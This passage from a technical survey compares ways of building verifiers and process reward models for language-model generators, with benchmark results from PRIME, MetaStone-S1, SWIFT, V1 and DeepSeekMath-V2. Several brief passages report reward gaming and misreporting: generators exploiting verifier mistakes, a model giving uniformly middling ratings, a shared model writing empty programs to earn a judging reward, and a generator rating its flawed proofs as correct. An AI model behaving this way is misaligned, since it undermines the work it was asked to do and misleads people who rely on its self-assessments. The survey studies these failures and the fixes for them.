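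A copy of the generator also starts with weights adapted to the generator's notation and phrasing, so verifier training can focus on distinguishing correct from incorrect work. But an unrelated model might adapt just as well after training on enough of the generator's solutions. Meta's developers used new data to keep their reward model accurate on the text it had to score, repeatedly collecting comparisons between responses from the latest chat model.

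*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) describes it as standard to give the reward model the generator's architecture, and often its starting checkpoint. *MM-PRM* (2025), which scores solutions to problems with images, starts from the generator itself. That generator is an 8B model fine-tuned on about 4 million mathematics problems, and the PRM was then trained from it on about 747,000 step labels.

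The 7B Qwen PRM also starts from the model that wrote the solutions in its best-of-8 test. It beat majority voting there by a small margin, which suggests that a verifier built from the generator can choose usefully among the generator's solutions.

### The blind-spot worry

A copy may also inherit the generator's mistakes. For example, if the generator has learned to simplify $\sqrt{x^2}$ to $x$ even when $x$ could be negative, the copy will probably accept such steps unless the training labels mark enough of them as wrong. A model with different training might not make the same error.

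Some evidence suggests that models overlook their own errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tsui with 14 open models. When checking their own work, the models missed 64.5% of their errors on average, but they caught the same errors when these came from an outside source.

This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems. The models had the same weights in both conditions, so those weights must have contained the knowledge needed to find the errors. The conditions differed in how the error reached the model. A separate PRM learns to judge every solution the same way, whoever wrote it, which may remove much of the problem.

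### How PRIME turns a copy into a PRM

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) relies on copying more heavily than any other work discussed here. Its method, PRIME, starts with three copies of one supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. The first is the generator, which reinforcement learning will improve. The second becomes the PRM, and the third is a reference model that stays fixed.

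The PRM has no scoring head. It keeps its ordinary output layer, and the reward for each token comes from comparing its probabilities with those of the reference model:

$$r(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the PRM gives to token $y_t$ given the preceding text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability for the same token, and $\beta$ is a constant, which Cui and colleagues set to 0.05. If the PRM gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.3, the reward is 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035. The reward is negative when the PRM gives a token a lower probability than the reference model does. These rewards are called implicit because no part of the network outputs them directly. The idea comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which used it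 for best-of-N selection.

The token rewards add up to a score for the whole solution. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as an ordinary PRM but needs only one label per solution, marking whether the final answer is right.

Suppose the PRM gives each of 40 tokens in a solution twice the probability that the reference model does, and both models give the remaining tokens the same probability. The score is then about 1.39, which the function $\sigma$ from the scoring-head formula turns into a probability of 0.80 that the solution is right. The loss is 0.22 if the answer is right and 1.61 if it is wrong.

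To reduce this loss, the PRM has to raise the probability of tokens in correct solutions and lower the probability of tokens in wrong ones. If a token appears equally often in both, the two effects should cancel and leave its reward near zero. In the earlier class-average example, most attempts would begin with the same sum, but the unusual expression 80 × (20 + 1) would appear mainly in attempts that fail. Its tokens would therefore get negative rewards, even though nobody labeled that step.

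This setup also lets PRIME skip a separate reward-modeling stage. A new scoring head usually starts with random weights, so a developer has to train it before its scores mean anything. PRIME's PRM starts identical to the reference model, so every ratio is 1 and every token reward is zero. At first the generator learns only from final answers, which a program checks. The token rewards grow as the PRM learns.

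In each round, the generator writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and the program checks the answers. PRIME discards problems on which the generator's success rate is too high or too low. It trains the PRM on the remaining solutions, then updates the generator using both the token and outcome rewards. This gives the PRM fresh labels on the current generator's work every round.

Cui and colleagues tested PRIME on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks. The SFT model averaged 28.8% on them. After 240 steps of reinforcement learning, the average rose to 36.9% with outcome rewards alone and 41.0% with PRIME. Each step took 28% longer with PRIME, but it needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, so it took about half the time overall.

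The reference model can change during training. Cui and colleagues got similar results when they used the generator's recent probabilities as the reference. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) does the same for models that act over many turns, but gives one reward per action instead of per token.

### PRIME with other starting points

Cui and colleagues compared a PRM that started as an unmodified copy of the SFT model with EurusPRM, which they made by training the same SFT model on another 500,000 examples generated by Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The SFT copy led to clearly better training rewards and test accuracy, even when EurusPRM was also updated during reinforcement learning.

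When Cui and colleagues froze EurusPRM, it was at first highly accurate at telling the generator's correct solutions from its wrong ones, but it got steadily worse as the generator changed. PRMs that kept learning improved over the same period. Cui and colleagues suspect that the plain copy of the generator did better than EurusPRM because it learned only from the current generator's solutions, while EurusPRM had first adapted to text from other models.

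This experiment suggests that training on other models' solutions can do harm, and that a fixed verifier goes out of date whatever checkpoint it started from. It doesn't compare starting from the generator with starting from an unrelated model, because both PRMs derive from the generator's weights.

The researchers also skipped the SFT stage and started from base models. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the generator outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on mathematics within 32 steps and learned much faster than it did from the SFT version. A 32B base model outperformed Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct within 16 steps, but its progress soon leveled off. These runs changed the starting checkpoints of the generator, the PRM and the reference model together, so the speed-up may have little to do with the PRM.

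Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a PRM benefits from starting as a copy of the generator. The generator was always the Qwen2.5-7B base model, while the PRM started from the 3B, 7B or 14B version. The 7B PRM, the only one that started as an exact copy, had the best average on six mathematics tests, with 32.6% against 32.0% for the 3B PRM and 31.8% for the 14B one. Its whole lead comes from two AIME exams of 30 problems each. On the other four tests, the averages are 44.1% (3B), 44.0% (7B) and 43.9% (14B). Starting from an exact copy seems to have no real advantage over starting from another size of the same model in this experiment.

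### What the copy adds in training

Swamy and colleagues prove that using a copy of the generator as a reward model adds nothing in one idealized case, where the reward model scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Training this reward model on a fixed set of preferences, then training the generator against it, gives the same generator as training directly on those preferences. The proof assumes perfect optimization and a reward model that can represent exactly the same set of scoring rules as the generator.

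PRIME's reward has this form, except that it is relative to a reference model. The theorem doesn't rule out a benefit, because PRIME gets new labels in every round and its optimization is far from perfect. But it suggests that the benefit arises because the program that checks final answers supplies the information about what is correct, and the PRM assigns credit to individual tokens. Cui and colleagues similarly describe the token rewards as reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which generator would be best.

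PRIME's success only weakly supports the shared-knowledge argument, because PRIME doesn't test whether a verifier can recognize correct steps without an answer key.

Swamy and colleagues offer a reason why a copy might manage even this. For many problems, recognizing a good answer is simpler than producing one, so a network may need less data to learn to recognize good answers than to produce them. Their experiments on text summarization support this explanation, using reward models that start from the same SFT checkpoint as the generator.

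### When lineage matters

Malik and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that relatedness matters in training. They tested ORMs trained on preferences between responses, both as selectors and as training rewards. In both tests, the generator was the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B.

In the selection test, 113 reward models from several families each chose among 16 responses per prompt. Their scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with how well they chose. If an unrelated backbone seriously hurt selection, the correlation would probably have been lower.

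The results were different when the researchers trained the generator by reinforcement learning (PPO) with 17 reward models. Before training, the generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, while the version of Tulu trained directly on preference pairs averages 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 brought the generator to about that level, so a reward model's benchmark score made little difference above a modest minimum. But results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different lineage than the generator.

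In the main example, reward models that started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher on the benchmark than those that started from the generator's own SFT checkpoint, but they worked less well as rewards for training the generator. Both checkpoints descend from the same Llama base model, so a shared pretrained ancestor was not enough to prevent the worse training results. These results were still worse when Malik and colleagues reduced the penalty for moving away from the original generator.

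Reward models also did worse when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO, although the starting checkpoint had a larger effect. This suggests that familiarity with the material matters as well as knowledge. The researchers advise developers to train their own checkpoint with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the finished model.

One possible reason for the difference between the tests is that selection depends only on the order of the scores, while training can also depend on the gaps between them. A reward model that gives a right answer 0.51 and a wrong one 0.50 leads to the same selection as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1, but the generator may learn much more slowly from it. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the spread of scores on the generator's responses affects reinforcement learning. A change of lineage might narrow that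 spread, but this is a guess.

Reinforcement learning trains the generator to exploit the verifier's mistakes, so it also makes errors that both models miss more common. PRIME limits this risk by checking final answers throughout training, which catches errors that change the answer. A fixed PRM used without an answer key lacks this protection, whether or not it started as a copy of the generator.

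Tokenization can also limit the choice of starting model. PRIME assigns a reward to every token, so its PRM has to divide text into the same tokens as the generator, which usually means using a model from the same family. Malik and colleagues used only reward models with the generator's tokenizer for a similar reason. A verifier that scores finished solutions can read them as text, so a developer can choose a model from any family.

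### Do other families catch more errors?

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested whether a model's answer is more likely to be wrong when another model assigns it low probability. Their verifiers are language models with no verifier training and score whole answers rather than individual steps, so the results bear only indirectly on PRMs.

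The verifier reads the question and the answer in one pass. Gorbett and Jana measure its surprise by its perplexity, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability for each one:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_v(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

If the verifier gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer's perplexity is 1.1. If the probability is 0.02, the perplexity is 50. In one example, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. Qwen2.5-7B gives that year a low probability, which flags the error.

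They also measured each generator's perplexity on its own answers. An exact copy with no further training would give the same values, so this is a simple test of the blind-spot worry. The table gives the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher perplexity than a right one, and guessing would give 0.50. MMLU is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA requires short factual answers, here without any supporting text.

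| Test | Generator | Verifier | Generator on itself | Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | OLMo 7B | Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | 0.79 | 0.75 |
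| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B | 0.85 | 0.74 |

On MMLU and GSM8K, a second model is far better than the generator at spotting errors in the generator's answers. This is partly because each generator always picked its most likely next token, so it rarely assigned its own answers a low probability, even when they were wrong. Training a copy of the generator on labeled solutions could remove much of this disadvantage.

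Gorbett and Jana conclude that on MMLU a verifier of the same size from another family is enough. Across their pairs, the verifier's success barely correlated (0.11) with how much better it was than the generator at answering the questions. But models of the same size can differ in ability, as in the most successful pair, where Qwen answers 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%.

On TriviaQA, a stronger verifier helped more. Llama 8B, which is about the same size as Qwen 7B, detected Qwen's errors less well than Qwen's own uncertainty did. This fits the shared-knowledge argument, because a verifier that never learned a fact will also assign the right answer a low probability.

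The Llama 1B results don't support a general preference for other families. Llama 8B did better than Qwen 7B on MMLU and TriviaQA, and the two tied on GSM8K, even though Qwen solves 90% of those problems and Llama 8B only 61%. A model from the same family may have an advantage with this method because perplexity also depends on wording, which tends to be similar within a family. A trained PRM should depend less on wording, so this advantage might disappear.

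### When verifiers make the same mistakes

The value of a different family is easier to see when a system checks a solution several times and returns it only if every check accepts it. Han models this case. Let $p$ be the share of the generator's solutions that are correct, and suppose the verifier accepts all of them. Each wrong solution has its own chance $\alpha$ of passing a single check. After $k$ checks, the share of accepted solutions that are correct is

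$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ is the average of $\alpha^k$ over the generator's wrong solutions. The next table assumes that half of the solutions are correct and that a single check misses 30% of the wrong ones. In the first case, every wrong solution has the same 30% chance of passing each check. In the middle case, which Han calculates, the verdicts on a wrong solution have a correlation of 0.3. In the last, 30% of the wrong solutions always pass and the others never do.

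| Checks | Independent misses (%) | Correlated misses (%) | Fixed blind spot (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| 2 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 76.9 |
| 5 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 76.9 |
| 10 | Over 99.9 | 98.2 | 76.9 |

The three cases look identical after one check, so testing single verdicts can't distinguish them. Later checks help less when misses are correlated, because the wrong solutions that remain are the ones the verifier is most likely to accept. If the verifier also rejects some correct solutions, extra checks can lower the share of remaining solutions that are correct.

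A discriminative PRM normally gives the same solution the same score every time, so repeating it matches the last column. A generative PRM's written checks vary between runs, so repeating it can match the middle column. To do better, Han recommends adding a verifier from another family or a different source of evidence, such as running code. The formula applies to the generator's own errors, so a verifier that does well on other models' errors may still do badly on the generator's.

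Han's results come from mathematics and simulated data, so they don't establish how correlated real PRMs are. A verifier from a different model family is unlikely to be fully independent. Han cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families, acting as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

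## Can the generator and the verifier share one network?

One network can both write solutions and score them, and several recent systems do this well, but an early attempt failed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) used reinforcement learning to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue stories and summarize articles. The rewards came from an ORM trained on people's choices among four texts. The researchers wanted a single network with two heads, one for writing and one for scoring. They hoped that training the network to write would improve its scoring, that the verifier would stay strong enough that the generator couldn't exploit it, and that the two tasks could share computation.

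Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to share one network between the generator and the verifier, then gave up. The verifier had at most 60,000 labeled samples, while the generator trained on 2 million episodes. Training the generator kept changing the shared weights, and keeping the network good at scoring would have required many passes over the same labels, causing it to overfit. They instead used two separate networks that started from the same pretrained model, and published no scores for the shared version.

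Human labels were scarce, but when a program can check the final answer, every solution the generator writes gets a label, so the verifier has as much data as the generator. PRIME uses these labels but still keeps its PRM as a separate copy.

Researchers combine generation and verification in three ways. Some freeze the generator and train a small head to read its internal states. Others keep training the main body of the network with a writing head and a scoring head attached. Still others use a single model with no scoring head, which writes either solutions or critiques depending on the prompt.

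### How MetaStone-S1 scores its own drafts

*Test-Time Scaling with Reflective Generative Model* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MetaStone-S1, in which a writing head and a scoring head share a trunk. The researchers started from reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The scoring head chooses among several of the model's long drafts, and the model writes its final answer from the chosen one. The scorer is called SPRM but is unrelated to the SPRM of Bao and colleagues.

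Long drafts have no marked steps, so MetaStone-S1 cuts them wherever the model writes a token containing a period followed by a blank line. If several such tokens come in a row, it cuts only at the first. The model already uses these tokens, so it doesn't have to learn a new format.

At each cut, the head reads the internal state from the second-to-last layer. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoid the last layer because its state mainly serves to predict the next token. The head has two linear layers and outputs a score between 0 and 1. It adds 5 million parameters to the 1.5B model, 26 million to the 7B model and 53 million to the 32B model.

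The score of a draft with $n$ steps is the geometric mean of its step scores $r_t$:

$$S = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{n} r_t\right)^{1/n}$$

Unlike the product of the step scores, their geometric mean doesn't penalize length. Ten steps or a hundred steps at 0.95 both give 0.95. But a single bad step hardly changes the score of a long draft, since 99 steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 still give 0.92. This may be useful for reasoning models, which often make a mistake and then correct it.

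The only label is $y$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Giving that label to every step would mark many good steps as bad. The training loss therefore includes a weight $w_t$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t\left[\,y\log r_t + (1-y)\log(1-r_t)\,\right]$$

The weight is 1 if the head's current score falls on the same side of 0.5 as the label, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a draft reaches a wrong answer and its four steps score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The ordinary loss would push all four scores down, and the 0.8 hardest. The weighted loss pushes down only the 0.3 and the 0.2, because the first and last steps have weight 0. This keeps the head from training on a bad label if the first step was correct, but gives it no direct correction if that step was wrong.

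The generator trains with reinforcement learning on final answers while the head trains on the same drafts. At first the scores of right and wrong drafts move together, but they separate after about 10 training steps for the 1.5B model, 20 for the 7B model and 50 for the 32B model.

The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 exam.

| Generator | Without the scorer | Best of 2 drafts | Best of 8 | Best of 32 |
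| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 39.3 | 44.0 | 53.1 | 57.9 |
| 7B | 54.7 | 60.7 | 66.3 | 70.2 |
| 32B | 79.9 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 85.2 |

### Does sharing explain the result?

Wang, Wang and colleagues also had two separate 72B verifiers, the Qwen ORM and the Qwen PRM described earlier, choose among 32 drafts. The next table compares them with the model's own head, trained with either the ordinary loss or the filtered one. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems, and the head's training data included no programming.

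| Verifier | AIME 2024, 1.5B generator | AIME 2024, 7B generator | LiveCodeBench, 1.5B | LiveCodeBench, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate 72B ORM | 55.8 | 63.5 | 26.8 | 42.3 |
| Separate 72B PRM | 56.7 | 68.8 | 26.8 | 42.8 |
| Own head, ordinary loss | 56.7 | 69.1 | 27.9 | 43.9 |
| Own head, filtered loss | 57.9 | 70.2 | 28.1 | 44.4 |

The researchers conclude that sharing parameters produces good guidance without a large separate verifier. The head's leads over the 72B PRM on AIME 2024, 1.2 and 1.4 points, each amount to less than half a problem. Averaging over 64 repetitions reduces sampling noise, but the test still has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 the leads shrink to 0.4 and 0.3 points, and with the ordinary loss the head and the PRM score about the same on AIME 2024. The safer conclusion is that the head matches the 72B PRM, which is still impressive for 5 million extra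 parameters. The comparison also leaves out majority voting.

The head may have beaten the 72B PRM because its training data matched the test, rather than because it shares the generator's network. The head learned from this generator's own drafts, while the 72B PRM learned from short solutions by Qwen's math models. Here the PRM has to score long drafts by other models, which may try an approach, abandon it and start again. A PRM trained to find the first wrong step could reject such a draft for an error that the generator later fixed.

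Sharing one network can't affect accuracy if the generator is frozen. An exact copy of the generator would compute the same internal states when reading a finished draft, so the same head would give the same scores. In that case, sharing only saves the compute needed to read the draft a second time. Sharing can make the scores more accurate only if training the two tasks together improves the trunk. The MetaStone team didn't test this, which would have required training a separate copy of the 7B reasoning model on the same drafts and labels.

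The closest available control comes from ORMs. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, trained a scorer called SWIFT on the internal states of frozen generators. For each token $t$, a linear function of the states in all layers gives a reward $r_t$ and a weight $g_t$ between 0 and 1. The score of the solution is the weighted average

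$$R = \frac{\sum_t g_t\,r_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters when the generator is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Guo and colleagues compared it with Eurus-7B, a separate reward model, and with a version of Eurus-7B that they trained further on the same generators' solutions. The table gives best-of-N accuracy, averaged over three generators and candidate counts of 4, 16 and 64.

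| Verifier | MATH | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eurus-7B | 51.0 | 84.8 |
| Eurus-7B, trained further on the generators' solutions | 51.1 | 88.4 |
| SWIFT | 57.5 | 89.0 |

On GSM8K, the matched data closes 3.6 points of the 4.2-point gap, so most of SWIFT's advantage seems to come from its training data. On MATH, the matched data closes almost none of the 6.5-point gap, so there must be another cause. It could be the generator's internal states, but Eurus-7B is also a different model from all three generators and may be a weaker backbone. A fine-tuned copy of each generator would have been a fairer baseline.

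### What a frozen generator already represents

Experiments on frozen generators help to answer a question from an earlier section, whether PRM training creates knowledge of errors or exposes knowledge the backbone already has.

Guo and colleagues averaged the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct over each solution to a MATH problem, compressed them to 50 numbers and trained a linear classifier to predict whether the solution was correct. The classifier was about 80% accurate at every layer. Always guessing "incorrect" would be about 53% accurate, because the generator solves about 47% of these problems.

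Some of that accuracy could come from recognizing hard problems, which doesn't help in choosing among solutions to the same problem. But when SWIFT chose among 64 candidate solutions to each problem, it raised this generator's accuracy on MATH from 47.2% to 62.6%, while the best separate reward model reached 53.4%. The internal states must therefore also carry information about individual solutions.

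Reasoning models also have information about whether an answer is correct while they are still working. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal states whether an intermediate answer was correct. The probes could often predict this before the model had finished writing the answer. Using a probe to decide when to stop reasoning cut the number of tokens by 24% without reducing accuracy. Without the probe, the models kept reasoning after they had the right answer, even though their internal states indicated that it was right.

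*ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a probe can judge individual steps. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters and takes a frozen generator's states from all layers as input. It passes them through a few small transformer layers, averages the result over the tokens in a step and predicts whether the step is right. Those transformer layers can do some computation of their own, so SWIFT's linear scorer is more direct evidence that the information is already in the generator.

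The probe was trained on about 32,000 solutions to PRM800K problems. Either DeepSeek-R1 or the generator itself labeled the steps, and the generator was shown the correct final answer while it labeled. The table below compares how well probes on Qwen3-8B find wrong steps with how well the 7B Qwen PRM does. The metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if a verifier can flag most wrong steps without flagging many correct ones.

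| Verifier | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random scores | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| 7B Qwen PRM | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Probe, labels from DeepSeek-R1 | 0.488 | 0.639 | 0.582 |
| Probe, generator's own labels | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

The probes come close to the PRM in mathematics and beat it elsewhere, although both were trained only on mathematics. Labels from the generator itself worked slightly better than labels from a far larger model, so the probes are among the few small verifiers in this literature that needed no larger teacher, though they did need the correct answers. As with MetaStone-S1, the probes were trained on solutions from the same generator they were tested on, an advantage the PRM lacked.

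### Blocking one task's gradients

When both tasks train the trunk, updates from one can undo what the trunk learned from the other. One safeguard is to let a task train only its own head. To do this, an engineer takes the gradient of that task's loss, which determines how each weight is adjusted, and sets the part that would reach the trunk to zero. If the scoring task is blocked this way, the trunk learns only to write, and the scoring head is a probe on a generator that keeps changing. Blocking the writing task instead leaves the trunk learning only to score.

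Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, train reward models with a method that encourages neighboring points in a response to have similar scores when the next token is easy to predict. The method needs a generator to supply the token probabilities, and they usually train one first as a separate model. To save computation, they also tried attaching a writing head to the reward model's trunk and blocking the head's gradients from reaching the trunk. They tested this on ORMs built on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

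| Training samples | Separate generator | Shared trunk, writing gradients blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,000 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10,000 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| 40,000 | 75.8 | 74.7 |

Sharing one network doesn't hurt performance with little data, but lowers it by about a point with more, possibly because the trunk becomes more specialized in scoring as training goes on and provides less information that the writing head can use. Little can be inferred about MetaStone-S1 from this experiment, because the writing head tested here only has to supply probabilities, not solve problems.

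### One model that writes solutions and critiques

A model can also judge its own solutions by writing a critique, without a scoring head. Most of these generative verifiers judge whole solutions.

Without training, models often overrate their own work. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Instruct write 16 programs for each problem and rate each from 1 to 10. On one problem it gave the top rating to 12 of the 16 programs, although only four were correct. Having the model choose by comparing two programs at a time, instead of rating them separately, raised accuracy from 39.4% to 46.1% on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems.

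The researchers then trained the same model to do both jobs by reinforcement learning. It writes several programs for a problem, tests show which are correct, and the model learns to rate pairs of these programs. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the reward for judging a pair is

$$r = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\in\{A,B\}} \mathbb{1}\big(|v_i-y_i|\le 0.2\big)\,\big(1-|v_i-y_i|\big)$$

where $v_i$ is the model's rating of program $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if not, and the term $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rating a correct program 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1 earns 0.9. Rating both 0.5 earns nothing. Without the 0.2 limit, the model learned to give every program a middling rating, which is safe but useless.

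A second failure occurs only in shared models, because a separate verifier can't influence the solutions it receives. If a shared model also earns rewards for judging pairs of wrong programs, it can make the judging easy by writing empty programs. It loses the reward for solving the problem but reliably earns the one for judging. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training only on pairs with at least one correct program.

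This experiment is the best evidence that training the two tasks together can help. The combined model used half of its samples for writing programs and half for judging them, while a comparison model used all of its samples for writing. The combined model still solved more problems in a single attempt, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. Learning to judge improved the model's writing, which is the reverse of the effect Ziegler and colleagues had hoped for. The researchers didn't train a separate verifier of the same size, so it remains unclear whether the shared model judges better than a specialized one would.

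In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write and check mathematical proofs, which have no final answer for a program to compare. They first trained a verifier on proofs scored by experts, teaching it to write a critique and give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a generator, starting from the verifier's weights. This was evidently not enough to make the generator report flaws in its own proofs. When it had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

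The researchers therefore rewarded the self-assessment as well. Proof quality makes up 76% of the reward and the accuracy of the assessment 24%, and the separate verifier judges both. A worthless proof receives 0.24 if the generator critiques it accurately and 0 if the generator rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment receives 1.

Training then alternated between writing proofs and checking them. From the second round on, each new verifier started from a model that combined the writing and checking skills of the previous round. In the final tests, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, though Shao and colleagues had needed a separate verifier to train it. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs, wrote 64 critiques of each and used the critiques to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, it fully solved five of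 the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies self-rewarding to individual steps. The model generates six possible next steps, compares them in pairs with written explanations, and continues from the best one. The best and worst steps then become training data for the same model. Over three rounds, accuracy on MATH rose from 69.5% to 73.3% for the 7B version and from 75.6% to 76.6% for the 72B version.

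However, the model learned to judge from about 4,200 comparisons that a separate 72B PRM selected and OpenAI's o1 explained. Its preferences as a judge also seem to have affected the steps it writes. On MATH, the 72B version's average number of steps fell from 8.4 to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 tokens, which the researchers attribute partly to those preferences. Longer steps may be better, but the same pattern would appear if the model favored steps just for being long.

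### Memory and computation

The clearest advantage of sharing is that it adds little compute or memory. Suppose a 7B generator writes a 10,000-token draft with 100 steps. By the earlier rule of two operations per parameter per token, that takes about 140 trillion operations. The table shows what each way of checking the draft would add, assuming that a written critique takes 1,000 tokens and weights take two bytes per parameter.

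| Verifier | Extra memory for weights (gigabytes) | Extra operations per draft (trillions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26-million-parameter head | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Generator's own critique | 0 | 14 |
| Separate 7B PRM | 14 | 140 |
| Separate 72B PRM | 144 | 1,440 |

The 72B PRM needs ten times as much computation to read the draft as the generator needed to write it. Checking the draft with the head instead adds almost no computation.

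The figure for the generator's own critique applies when the critique comes straight after the draft, so the generator can reuse its stored states. If the critique starts from a new prompt, the model has to process the draft again, and the figure rises to 154 trillion operations. Comparing drafts in pairs takes even more computation. Singh and colleagues often used 32 comparisons for 16 programs, so the model processed each program four times on average.

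A verifier head adds little compute only if the software saves the generator's internal states while the generator writes the solution. Otherwise, the generator has to process the solution again, which takes as much compute as running a separate verifier of the same size. Users of closed models usually can't access the internal states. A head also works only with the network it was trained on.

### When the generator changes

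Any verifier can become less accurate when the generator learns to write differently. If the verifier is a head on the generator's trunk, training the generator also changes the internal states that the head takes as input, so the head could misjudge even an old solution that it used to score correctly.

The simple head described earlier multiplies one number in the internal state by 1.5, where the number was 2 after a correct step and −2 after a wrong one. If an update to the generator lowers this number by 2.5 everywhere, the score for a correct step falls from 0.95 to 0.32, and the score for a wrong step falls from 0.05 to 0.001. The head still ranks correct steps above wrong ones, so best-of-N would work as before, but a threshold of 0.5 would now reject every step. A larger change to the trunk could spoil the ranking too.

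One solution is to retrain the head after each update, which takes little compute and money. Ni and colleagues needed four GPU-hours to train a probe, plus about $200 for labels. MetaStone-S1 trains the head and the generator at the same time, which avoids the delay between updating the generator and retraining the head. A developer could also keep a frozen copy of the old generator and run the head on that, but this gives up the savings from sharing a network, and the verifier still has to score text unlike its training data.

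Ziegler and colleagues retrained their separate ORM 19 times while the generator was learning, each time starting from the original pretrained model. In summarization, people preferred the resulting generator to one trained with a fixed ORM in roughly two thirds of comparisons. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes a compromise that takes less compute, updating only the head of a separate reward model during reinforcement learning and keeping its backbone frozen.

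Singh and colleagues tested whether models that write critiques benefit from fresh training data. They trained one version to judge programs the current model had just written, and another to judge programs the original model had written before training began. The version trained on fresh programs did better on all three coding benchmarks.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues used 500 pairs of steps to measure whether their model still judged steps well as it learned to solve problems. They did not train it further on judging after the first stage.

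| Stage | 7B judging accuracy (%) | 72B judging accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, with three examples in the prompt | 57.2 | 73.4 |
| After learning to judge and solve | 92.8 | 95.6 |
| After first self-rewarding round | 91.6 | 95.8 |
| After second round | 92.0 | 95.2 |
| After third round | 92.2 | 95.6 |

The researchers see a slight decline in the model's judging ability followed by a recovery, but the largest change after the first stage is six pairs out of 500, which could easily be chance. The updates were small, with no more than 1,200 problems in any round. Because the test pairs never changed, the results show only that the model stayed about as good at judging the old steps. The researchers didn't measure how well it judged the new steps it had learned to write.

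## Can a small verifier improve a larger generator?

A small verifier can often improve on a larger generator's single attempt, but beating a majority vote among that generator's solutions is harder. Two influential papers reached opposite conclusions about small verifiers, partly because one compared them with a single attempt and the other with a majority vote.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced GSM8K and trained verifiers for it. Their generators and verifiers were GPT-3 models with 6 or 175 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a generator on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. The verifier learned to predict that label after each token, which makes it an ORM with a running score. At test time, it chose among 100 solutions to each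 problem.

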